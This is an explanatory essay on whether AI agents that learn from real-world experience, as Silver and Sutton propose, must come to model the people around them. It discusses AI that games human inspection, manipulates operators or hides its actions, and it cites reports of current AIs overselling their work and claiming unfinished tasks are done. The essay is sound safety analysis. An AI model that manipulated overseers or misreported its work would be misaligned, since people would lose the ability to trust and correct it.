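# Whether learning from real-world experience forces AI agents to model the humans around them

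## What is the proposal that AI should learn from its own experience?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and changes its behaviour to get a higher number. This method produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote, and then from people grading or correcting their answers. Some researchers now argue that AI should return to learning mainly from what happens when it acts.

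*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement of this view. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and helped build its game-playing programs. Sutton invented several of the field's basic methods and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver compared today's AI to a student cramming for an exam, and the AI he has in mind to a baby exploring its world.

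Both men have since founded companies on the idea. Kahn (2026) put the value of Silver's London startup at $5 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect much more progress from language models, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports.

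### The vocabulary, with a health assistant as the example

Silver and Sutton's recurring example is a health assistant connected to a user's wearable device. The assistant is the agent, which chooses what to do. Its environment is everything outside the agent that responds to it, which here means the watch, the phone, the local gym, the user's body and the user. At each step the agent receives an observation (last night's sleep, this morning's pulse, a message) and takes an action (suggest a run, recommend an earlier bedtime, stay silent). It also receives a reward, a single number that its designers might compute from resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. The agent's experience is the growing record of these observations, actions and rewards.

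A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable settings called weights. An untrained assistant might send reminders at random hours. If people tend to sleep longer after reminders at ten in the evening than after reminders at two in the morning, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the assistant sends evening reminders more often, without anyone having to tell it that people dislike being woken up.

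Many good actions take time to show results, and an exercise programme may not change the user's resting heart rate for weeks. The agent therefore tries to maximise a long-run total, usually written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A value function estimates this total from the agent's current situation. Suppose the estimate is 50. The user goes for a run, the day's reward is 1, and the estimate for everything after that day is now 53. Ignoring γ, the new total is 54, which is 4 more than the agent expected. This difference makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever suggestion led to the run, long before the resting heart rate changes, and it also corrects the old estimate. Sutton invented this method, called temporal difference learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh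 Patel, he explained it using chess, where capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning and that rise reinforces the capture (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*).

An agent may also have a world model, which is enough information to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. With a world model, the assistant could predict what tomorrow's readings will look like if it recommends a run tonight. Sutton stressed to Patel that an agent learns its world model from everything it observes, and that the reward is only a small part of that. The assistant can therefore learn a good deal about its user that its designers did not put into the reward.

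The usual way to build the same assistant starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of human text, including medical articles, advice columns and complaints about insomnia. The assistant has therefore learned a lot about sleep and tired people before it meets its user. Sutton does not think this amounts to a world model, because in his view a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel disagreed, saying that these systems seem to him to have the best world models anyone has built, and that one can ask them how a user is likely to reply. Sutton answered that when a prediction is substantive, the predictor can be surprised, and changes when its prediction fails. This is a demanding standard, but a language model with fixed weights can still adjust within one conversation, as Patel also said, and Silver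 and Sutton's own definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm allows for this kind of adaptation as well as changes to the weights.

### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton give two reasons why they think human data will not improve AI much further. The first is that developers have used up most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and progress from imitation alone is slowing. They give no measurement of the slowdown. Their claim covers only progress from imitation, so the large gains that language models have since made with the help of reinforcement learning do not contradict it.

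The other reason, which seems the stronger of the two, would hold even if the supply of human writing were endless. That writing doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or drugs nobody has found. A system might still produce something new by combining ideas that people have written down, but it would need a way to tell good combinations from bad ones. For a question no one has settled, that test has to come from outside the written record, for example from a proof checker or an experiment.

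Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems in a computer-checkable formal language. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by working with the checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They expect a similar thousand-to-one ratio elsewhere, with AI starting from a little human data and then learning from far more experience.

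The example may not carry over to goals such as a user's health, because a proof checker gives fast, inexpensive and error-free feedback and health does not. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a different kind of problem, closer to computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world by acting there. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning mastered one game after another in simulators, where the problem was closed and the reward exact, but did not make the leap to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models then offered breadth, and most of the field adopted them. In their account, the field lost systems that could discover things for themselves, as AlphaZero did when it found new strategies for chess and Go. Silver and Sutton are betting that this ability can now be combined with the breadth of language models.

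### Four expected features

The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would differ from a chatbot in how long they learn, what they can do and observe, where their rewards come from and how they reason.

A chatbot works in short episodes and carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to have one continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years. The health assistant would follow its user's sleep, activity and diet and adjust its advice to the trends. It could also accept short-term harm, such as a week of sore legs, for the sake of a later gain. Such a stream would also be a very detailed record of one person.

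The agent's actions and observations would be grounded in the environment, whereas a chatbot mostly takes in and produces text. Agents would run code, operate a computer through the screen and keyboard that people use, read environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. Some of these channels use interfaces built for people, while others, such as direct calls from one program to another, don't involve people at all.

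Silver and Sutton distinguish rewards based on what they call human prejudgement from grounded rewards, the distinction most important to the rest of their case. Much current training relies on prejudgement, in which an expert judges the assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent trained this way cannot find a strategy that its rater fails to appreciate. A grounded reward comes from the consequences of the advice, such as whether a user's resting heart rate has fallen some weeks after they follow it. A person may still supply the measurement, as when users report how tired they feel after exercise, and a user's stated goal can determine which measurements count.

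The last feature is how agents reason. Current systems often write out intermediate steps in human language before they answer. Silver and Sutton consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation, and they expect agents to find better ones, perhaps without words. They also worry that agents trained on human reasoning will inherit its errors. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same. One method they propose is to give the agent a world model, which it corrects when predictions fail and uses to compare possible actions before taking one.

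### The people in the environment

The experience Silver and Sutton describe includes interaction with people. Their agents learn "predominantly" from experience, and they object to interaction through human dialogue *alone* and to reasoning *solely* in human terms. They write in a footnote that "a dog learns entirely from experience, but human interaction is part of its experience." Most dogs are fairly good at predicting what their owners will do, even though they have never read any human text.

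Their example of a world model is similar. The health assistant is choosing whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. For each option, its world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep will change and what the user will say in later conversations. Predicting the dialogue means predicting a person's behavior. So does predicting heart rate, because recommending a gym won't affect it unless the user goes. To predict heart rate well, the assistant must somehow account for whether this user is likely to go.

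Sutton readily accepts this. He told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. One of his examples of what an agent must learn on the job was what the particular people it works with are like and what they prefer, as opposed to what average people prefer. He sees this as a reason to favor learning from experience over learning from text.

Some of the essay's examples have no user. Silver and Sutton also imagine agents that search for stronger materials, with tensile strength as the reward, or that track carbon dioxide in the air. A materials simulator contains no people to model. It is therefore unclear whether learning from the real world forces agents to learn about people, or whether people appear in the essay's account of what agents know only because Silver and Sutton chose assistants as examples.

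Part of the question here is whether learning from real-world experience forces an agent to acquire a human model, meaning knowledge that predicts people. Pretraining makes this hard to test, because an agent that begins as a language model has absorbed a great deal about people before its first action, so its later behavior cannot show that the knowledge came from experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains that AlphaProof itself combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Patel told Sutton that others expect learning from experience to build on language models in this way. Sutton thinks a language model is the wrong place to start, and an agent trained without human text, as he prefers, would provide a clearer test.

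Some researchers would prefer an agent with no model of humans. In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that people's approval of a system's work is better evidence that the work is good when the system doesn't know what looks good to people. They add that a system with a good psychological model of people can much more easily manipulate them or hide what it is doing.

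The other half of the question is whether a model of humans learned from experience would be less legible, meaning harder for people to inspect, than one learned from text. A language model learns about people from their own words, so there is some reason to hope that it organises this knowledge into concepts people recognise. The health assistant might learn about its user from pulse readings, ignored reminders and nights of bad sleep, none of which is labelled "discouraged" or "lying about the gym". Silver and Sutton acknowledge, in a single sentence, that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They do not say whether that would extend to what the systems have learned about people.

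## What counts as a model of a human?

Suppose a robot delivers linen along a hospital corridor and meets the same cleaner there every morning. It gains reward for fast deliveries and loses reward when it bumps into anything. After a few months, it gets past her much more smoothly than it did in its first week. The robot has obviously learned a model of a human on a loose definition, as has almost any machine that works near people, but on a strict definition it has not, and perhaps no robot of this kind ever would. Whether experience forces an agent to model people therefore depends heavily on the definition.

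For Kumar and Garrabrant, models of humans include any model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as what people ask for, do or approve of, as well as attempts to imitate other aspects of human thought and behaviour. One of their examples is a program that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a program could be very accurate without representing anybody's beliefs. They also warn that tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal some information about them, since even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them.

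An agent can also learn about people from places. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that people build much of their environment for their own use and give objects such as light switches simple controls that suit how people think about causes. The hospital corridor has handrails at the height of human hands, so a robot that has learned where the handrails are has learned a little about human bodies. If that is enough for a human model, then any agent that learns inside a building acquires one, and the question of whether experience forces agents to model humans becomes trivial.

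### Four grades of human model

It is more useful to separate four grades, which differ in how much they contain about a person.

The crudest candidate is an aggregate pattern. Demand for linen rises at nine o'clock and the corridor fills up, so the robot allows more time for its nine o'clock trips. Lange and Kording give the similar example of people watching a heap of marbles spill across a floor. They can't follow the separate collisions, but they can predict roughly how the heap as a whole will move. To test for an aggregate pattern, the hospital could move every shift an hour later and change nothing else. A robot that relied on the pattern will mistime its trips until it learns the new hours. A robot that stores only one average delay for each hour of the day would pass this test by mistiming its trips, but it makes the same predictions whether a cleaner, a surgeon or nobody is ahead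 of it.

Behaviour prediction concerns a particular person. For example, the robot may have learned that this cleaner mops the left side of the corridor first and then walks back to her trolley. To test this, we could replace her for a week with a colleague who starts on the right. If the robot's predictions get worse although the hour, the mop and the trolley are the same, it had learned something about her, but it may still have only a long list of what usually follows what. Suppose she leaves her trolley by the lift, and a porter pushes it to the far end of the corridor while she is in a side room. The robot wrongly predicts that she will walk to the far end, because she has always walked to wherever the trolley was.

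A robot capable of mental-state attribution would predict that the cleaner will walk to the lift because she believes the trolley is there. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a similar test for children, the Sally-Anne task. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it to a box. Children pass if they say Sally will look in the basket. A robot could pass the trolley version with just two table entries, one for what the cleaner wants and one for where she last saw the trolley, and a model that simple would raise no welfare concerns.

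A detailed simulation might well worry people, because a system that predicted the cleaner by running a faithful copy of her thinking might create something that can suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant discuss this risk under the name "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating such beings. Detecting it would require what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, calls a nonperson predicate, a procedure that inspects a computation and certifies that it is not a person. *Behaviorist genie*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists a working nonperson predicate among the things designers might need. The predicate would have to resist loopholes and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to function. Watching the robot would not show whether it was running a suffering copy of the cleaner, because such a copy and a table of her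 habits could both predict that she will walk to the lift.

### Can behaviour show whether an agent reads minds?

A robot could pass the trolley test without modelling what the cleaner believes. It could follow a better rule about behaviour, which is that people look for a thing where they last faced it. This rule refers only to where the cleaner stood and which way she turned. Psychologists have run into the same problem with chimpanzees.

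In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for hidden food. The low-ranking animal went for the food more often when its rival had not seen the food being hidden. In another version, they replaced a rival that had seen the food being hidden with one that had not. Chimpanzees may therefore understand that seeing leads to knowing.

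Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, resist this conclusion. A chimpanzee could manage with the rule that a rival who was present and facing the food will go after it, and that a rival who was absent probably won't. Their argument applies well beyond this experiment. To work out that a rival has seen the food, a chimpanzee must first recognise a kind of behaviour, such as turning towards the food, and recognising that behaviour is enough to predict what the rival will do next.

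*Snipping or Editing?* reproduces the philosopher Elliott Sober's version of the dispute as two causal chains. In the mind-reading account, the dominant animal's behaviour leads the subordinate to form beliefs about that behaviour, which lead to beliefs about the dominant's mind, which lead the subordinate to act. The behaviour-reading account is the same except that it leaves out the beliefs about the mind. Both chains begin and end with the same observable events, so more controls of the same type do not distinguish between the two accounts. Philosophers and psychologists call this the "logical problem".

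Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test that avoids this problem. A chimpanzee first tries on a red bucket that leaves her in darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then sees people with these buckets over their heads for the first time. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she would have to be using her own experience of wearing it, because she has never seen how people in blue buckets behave.

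In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried a test of this kind on 47 apes (*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*). Each ape learned at close range that a cloth screen was either opaque or see-through, though both kinds looked the same from a distance. It then watched a film in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and stepped behind such a screen. While he was behind it, an ape-like character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, the apes that had learned the screen was opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. The other apes showed no preference. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a hundred. But seventeen apes looked at neither box, and the apes' first glances showed no difference, so the evidence is fairly modest.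 In a similar study, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, dogs failed to infer what someone else could see, which suggests that an animal can be good at predicting people without passing this test.

Kano and colleagues concede that a rule about behaviour might explain even their result. Perhaps the apes learned only that the screen blocks a straight line between an eye and an object, and expected the man to search where the object was when he last had a clear line to it. This seems contrived, since the older rule said nothing about screens, and a sceptic who can add a clause after every experiment can never be proved wrong. They also describe "minimal" mind reading, which falls between behaviour reading and full mind reading. An animal with this ability tracks where someone last encountered an object, but it has no general concept of belief and could not recognise that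 someone was mistaken about *what* an object is.

*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reported that bonobos point to a hidden treat more often when their human partner did not see where it went. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) replied that ordinary reward learning could produce this behavior. Earlier trials had taught the bonobos that a human who watched the hiding would hand over the treat even if they didn't point. When the human had not watched, a bonobo that didn't point got the treat only a third of the time.

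Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, compared the bonobos to a prisoner who bangs on the window at a passing stranger and points to the key outside. The prisoner can do this without any idea of what the stranger knows. Royka and Santos would want evidence that bonobos make positive predictions about what an ignorant person will do, such as surprise when that person finds a treat on the first try among fifty hiding places. Povinelli has become more pessimistic, and argues that researchers cannot fix the problem with the current type of experiment.

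The problem is worse for the corridor robot, because it learned everything it does through reward. It has also watched the cleaner on hundreds of mornings, so it has had plenty of chances to learn rules about her behaviour. But engineers have some advantages over primatologists. They can search the training records to check that a test situation is new, and they can run the screen test on two copies of one robot that differ only in what they have learned about the screen.

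Researchers can also alter the robot's internal activity. Suppose one internal variable records that the cleaner has not seen the trolley move. Changing it should change the robot's predictions about where she will walk, whether she will question the porter and how long she will search. If each prediction came from a separate rule, changing one rule would not change the other predictions. Researchers have begun to look for such variables in trained agents. A sceptic could still say that the variable only records whether the cleaner had a clear line of sight. This matters little for safety, because a robot that tracks what the cleaner has been able to see already has the information it would need to hide a spill from her.

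### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" was an early attempt to separate permitted models of people from forbidden ones. In Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The designers of a behaviorist genie prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still understand material objects and technology extremely well. Arbital explains the name by analogy with the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who worked at a time when scientists gained little prestige by talking about people's inner mental life. A behaviorist corridor robot might use average delays and the cleaner's habits, but nothing about what she wants or has seen.

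Arbital describes two ways to build such an AI. The AI might monitor its own modelling and switch to an approved model whenever a problem might become one about minds. Alternatively, its designers might use only algorithms they understand, rule out self-improvement and give the system little ability to model people from the start. Both designs depend on what happens inside the AI, which is sensible because the chimpanzee experiments could settle so little from behaviour alone.

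Recognising every case in which the AI is modelling a person is difficult. Arbital's requirement also covers models of things that people partly affect. In the corridor, these include the trolley, the queue at the lift and the wet patches on the floor, and a good enough model of where wet patches appear will contain the cleaner's route. Human monitors could approve each new subject by hand, but the AI might propose a new one every second.

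A commenter on the article objects that developers would hardly accept such a loss of ability for the sake of safety, and that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has something deeply wrong with it. These are objections to building a behaviorist genie, but the idea is still useful as a definition because it shows that an AI "without human models" could mean an AI with no human models above a certain grade.

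### Implicit and explicit models

A rule about which models an AI may use is easiest to apply when the model is a separate part of the system. An explicit model is one that an engineer could query, such as a component that takes the current camera image and returns the cleaner's likely position in ten seconds. Many reinforcement learning systems have no such component. In model-free reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy or its value estimates directly from experience. With this method, the robot learns to slow down near the side room. Lange and Kording cite model-free learning as a way to get adaptive behaviour "without any explicit internal model".

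The robot's policy may still contain an implicit human model. Suppose the robot slows down for this cleaner, who tends to step out without looking, but not for her colleague, who looks first. Then its weights hold information that distinguishes the two, even if no engineer can say where. This information counts as a human model because it helps to predict people. Replacing the cleaner with her colleague reveals this kind of model too, since that test only requires watching what the robot does. It is less clear what else one could recover from the policy. Slowing down shows that the robot treats a collision as more likely, but it may not show anything about which way the cleaner will turn. Still, an engineer can't ensure that a robot has no human model just by leaving out an explicit human-model component.

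### Measuring human modelling by degree

Human modelling should arguably also be treated as a matter of degree. Almost any useful AI needs some information about what people want. An AI that designs alloys may need very little, while one that sells insurance may need a great deal, and a yes-or-no definition hides most of this difference.

One possible measure is mutual information, which says how much one learns about one thing by looking at another. Suppose the cleaner is equally likely to be in any of four parts of the corridor. It takes two yes-or-no questions to find her, so the uncertainty, or entropy, of her position is 2 bits. If the robot's memory narrows her position down to two parts, one question remains, and the memory and her position share 1 bit. In general, if R is the state of the robot and C is the state of the cleaner,

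I(R; C) = H(R) + H(C) − H(R, C)

where H is entropy and H(R, C) is the entropy of the two taken together. Kumar and Garrabrant put their worry about human approval in these terms: when an AI models people, its output shares more information with the judgement of whoever checks it.

A thermostat shows why this measure is not enough. Suppose the one in the hospital corridor logs the temperature every minute. The readings change when the day staff arrive and when someone props open the outside door, so an analyst could work out the shift times from a year of readings. The log therefore shares many bits of information with the people in the building, but the thermostat doesn't predict what any of them will do. *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) makes a similar objection with a computer that uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container. Light from the object also strikes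 the computer's case and leaves microscopic traces. In principle these traces carry information about where the object is, but the case can't use it.

The measure can also come out too low, because mutual information depends on things that vary from one occasion to another. If everyone who enters the corridor avoids wet floors, that fact has no entropy, so a robot that learns it gains no bits, even though it has learned something general about people. The number of bits is also a poor guide to their importance. Whether the cleaner is watching the robot takes one bit to record, but a robot could use that bit to behave well only in front of her.

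A better measure would count only the information that changes what the agent does. An engineer could erase the thermostat's log without changing how it heats the corridor, but erasing what the robot has learned about the cleaner would make it start getting in her way again. An implicit model is hard to erase because the engineer first has to find out which of the robot's weights to change.

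## Why does it matter whether an agent models people?

Kumar and Garrabrant were warning about AI far more capable than a linen robot that knows where a hospital's cleaner will be at nine o'clock, which gives the hospital little reason to worry. When they published the warning in February 2019, Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind and Garrabrant was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote that almost all practical work on making such AI safe relied on teaching it about people, and they wanted researchers to try approaches that didn't. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) presented this as something the field should begin to prioritise. In the post itself, Kumar and Garrabrant asked only for this work to be done alongside the usual kind.

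Two years later, Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who disagreed with much of it. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of their conversation.

### Inspecting a transit system

Suppose engineers want an advanced AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. It produces sensible-looking designs and supports them with arguments and metrics. Should the engineers give it the real city's data and build what it proposes?

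Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on whether the AI models people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the city builds anything, the engineers can judge a design only by whether it looks good to them.
2. Some bad designs look good to them, and these may be easier to come up with than good designs.
3. An AI that has learned what people approve of can aim at looking good, whereas an AI that knows only about transit would produce a convincing bad design mostly by accident.
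4. Therefore, the engineers' approval is weaker evidence that a design is good if the AI models people.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of all designs are good, that a good design looks good 90% of the time, and that a bad one looks good 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 designs, 450 good ones and 50 bad ones pass inspection, so

P(good | passes) = 450 / (450 + 50) = 90%.

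Now suppose the AI knows its inspectors well enough that 60% of its bad designs look good. The same 450 good designs pass, but so do 300 bad ones. The chance that a passing design is good falls to 450/750, or 60%, even though the inspectors are no less careful than before.

This calculation assumes that knowing about people doesn't improve the designs, which seems wrong for a transit system, because an AI that understands commuters should design better routes for them. If 60% of bad designs still pass, the share of good designs would have to rise from 50% to about 86% to bring the chance back up to 90%. That improvement is big but not absurd, and a critic can reasonably say that getting the AI to produce good designs matters more than the inspection.

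It also matters which people the AI models. An AI that designs a transit system can hardly avoid learning that trains fill up at half past eight, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, but this aggregate pattern wouldn't help it fool an engineer. The third premise requires the AI to model the inspectors and to gain something from their approval. Training on human ratings supplies that incentive. In the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons describes a failure he calls "inflation", in which the trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy would, and the rater overestimates it by more than they would overestimate the best policy.

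A bad design from an AI without human models could still pass the engineers' review. If they reject a design, they will change the AI and try again, and this process favours flaws they can't see. Suppose every design is bad and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. Then the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem but expect it to be weaker than with an AI that models people, because engineers repeat this cycle far less often than an AI compares possible outputs while working. They compare an AI that models people to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The student's score keeps rising but becomes a worse and worse measure of what the student knows.

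There is some evidence that AI systems already produce work that looks better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's experience, that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This fits the audit argument, but it doesn't show that modeling people causes the behavior. Training could reward confident reports even if the system represents nothing about their reader, and the author had no equally capable AI that lacked knowledge of humans for comparison.

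In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah compares using AI for safety research to hiring people. An employer may hire someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. Shah thinks this risk is more severe with AI, but he treats it as something to mitigate, and it doesn't change his general attitude to handing safety research to AI.

### Telling honest thoughts from manipulative ones

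Knowledge of people that helps an AI get a bad design past an inspector would also help it break into secure systems, hide what it is doing or manipulate its operators. It could work out which mistakes its operators are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant say that modelling humans is "very close" to manipulating them "in design space". This could be read to mean that a small fault could turn a system that models humans into one that manipulates them.

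Garrabrant told Shah that he does think so, but had come to care more about a different kind of closeness, which the 2019 post had missed. He guessed that with perhaps twenty years of serious work, researchers looking inside an AI might learn to tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He saw "no hope" of telling whether an AI was thinking about people in order to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons.

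If he is right, a ban on all thought about people would be much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Suppose engineers find that an AI that designs transistors is predicting how its supervisor will react to a delay. They can stop it without working out why it made the prediction. They couldn't apply the same ban to Silver and Sutton's health assistant, because predicting its user's reactions is part of its job. A prediction that the user will ignore a blunt message is as useful for manipulating her as for giving her tactful advice.

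Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its proper work is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He had in mind methods such as training the AI on cases designed to make it misbehave, looking for internal signs of deception, and checking what it would have done in other circumstances. He also pointed out that avoiding human models would limit oversight. When people comment on how an AI reasons, and not only on whether its transistor works, their comments carry information about them. Engineers would have to give up a good deal of guidance to keep that information out.

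Garrabrant accepted that an AI that nobody teaches to reason has to find its own way to do it through a long search, which he likened to evolution, and that the result might be alien and hard to understand. He saw this as a different kind of risk from manipulation and wasn't confident which was worse. He wanted researchers to study both, and thought they were neglecting AI without human models.

The kind of agent Silver and Sutton propose could carry both risks. They want it to discover ways of thinking that people don't use and to spend months or years with a user. A person inspecting the agent might then face unfamiliar reasoning that includes a detailed model of that person.

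Shah also doubted that an AI's ignorance of people would protect anyone for long. He mostly accepted that it would help with an AI somewhat smarter than people, because an AI that behaves well only until it can get away with something worse must be able to predict what people will do. But a vastly more capable AI with its own goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the world, including people, and it could learn very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to depend on such a system forever. Shah's point seems especially hard to answer for agents that never stop learning, because an inspection that found no human model would be little evidence that the agent still lacked one months later.

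### Errors, threats and simulated minds

Kumar and Garrabrant warn that engineers might build the first very advanced AI slightly wrong because of bugs or confusion, and they want any system close to the intended design to be safe as well. If someone gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the objective of an AI meant to solve abstract puzzles, the AI will avoid solving them. The same mistake in an objective that accurately describes what makes human lives go well would lead the AI to try to make them go badly. An AI that knows nothing about human preferences could still do a great deal of damage, but it would be much less likely to produce the outcomes people dread most.

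OpenAI had a small accident of this type later in 2019, while using human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed another term in the objective, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

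This is good evidence that a trivial bug can turn information about human preferences against people. But the researchers could still correct the bug afterwards, and a reversed sign is mostly an embarrassment when developers can intervene. It would be catastrophic only if nobody could correct the AI, or if the AI did its damage before anyone checked.

The related risk of blackmail seems a weak reason to avoid human models. Hostile actors could threaten an AI that cares about human values, for example by promising to hurt people unless it cooperates. They couldn't blackmail an AI this way if it didn't care what happens to people, but that indifference would be a much bigger problem.

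The remaining reasons concern the human model itself. One is mind crime, the risk that a detailed simulation of a person might suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest that a search for a good way to predict people, who pursue goals, might produce a predictor that pursues goals of its own, though they think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that manipulation was the main reason for concern. It seems the strongest to me too, since it requires neither a sentient program nor a sign error.

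### The cost of leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AI without human models might not be very useful. Even if it could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, someone would still have to use this ability to bring about a better future, and giving a few people access to an extremely powerful machine does not obviously achieve that.

It would also be hard to tell such an AI what to do. If planners instruct it to minimise average travel time, it may propose a network with no stops in the poorer suburbs, because the planners forgot to say that those suburbs mattered. The usual remedy is to have the AI work out what the planners meant, which requires a model of the planners. On some tasks, the best approach may be to copy aspects of human thinking, and in doing so the AI could also learn a lot about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

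Shah thinks these difficulties are close to decisive. In a comment under Bensinger's transcript, he writes that a plausible route to success with very little human modelling seems much less likely than one that relies on oversight. During the conversation, he guessed offhand that a plan in which AI learns from human experts who have AI helpers was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant gave his own approach, AI without human models, a small but not negligible chance of being enough to "save the world", perhaps by helping to invent reliable brain scanning, and argued that this chance justified the research.

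Another commenter asked why companies would adopt any of these methods when something cheaper gives better results. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about this pressure, and that Garrabrant would probably say every plan has to include a hard step. This is a fair answer for a researcher choosing what to study, but it doesn't explain why a company would accept a less useful product.

Kumar and Garrabrant also suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by software would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But they wrote that agents operating directly in the real world would probably need human models, and Silver and Sutton want their agents to learn from experience there.

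### An agent that notices distress

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that acts by itself for months gives people fewer chances to step in. They also argue that learning from experience could bring safety benefits, and the one they stress most depends on the agent's knowledge of people.

A fixed system may keep behaving the same way after a machine breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas an agent that keeps learning can adapt. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" adds that, "perhaps even more importantly", such an agent could recognise when its behaviour is causing concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change what it does. David Silver, who co-wrote the paper, has also talked in an interview about a system that understands people's distress and happiness signals.

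Suppose the health assistant's nightly sleep reports have started to make its user anxious. To notice this, the assistant has to recognise anxiety in her short replies or raised pulse, then work out that the reports are the cause rather than a bad week at work. To find something better, it must predict how she would react to a shorter report or none, which is already behaviour prediction about a particular person. If she hides her anxiety out of politeness, the assistant will do better still if it can attribute mental states to her. A "stop" button would make her anxiety easier to recognise, but an agent that loses reward whenever she presses it still benefits from predicting when she will.

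The two approaches to safety therefore conflict. Silver and Sutton want the agent to learn what upsets people so that it can avoid doing it, while Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer an agent that never learns this. Both have a point, because an agent could use this knowledge to treat people better or to mislead them. If the assistant considers only its user's distress, writing a gentler report and leaving out the bad nights are equally good ways to calm her.

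The second benefit Silver and Sutton claim is that people can correct a mistaken reward over time. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward function long before that point, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. In principle, engineers could correct an agent this way even if it knew nothing about people. But someone has to notice the problem first, so the objection to the transit inspection applies here too. An agent that can predict what will worry its users may be able to keep them from worrying until it is too late to correct it.

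Finally, they claim that physical experience takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however capable the AI that designed it, and this may slow AI self-improvement. The benefit of this delay doesn't depend on agents modeling people, but it is smaller where agents can learn from software, as AlphaProof did.

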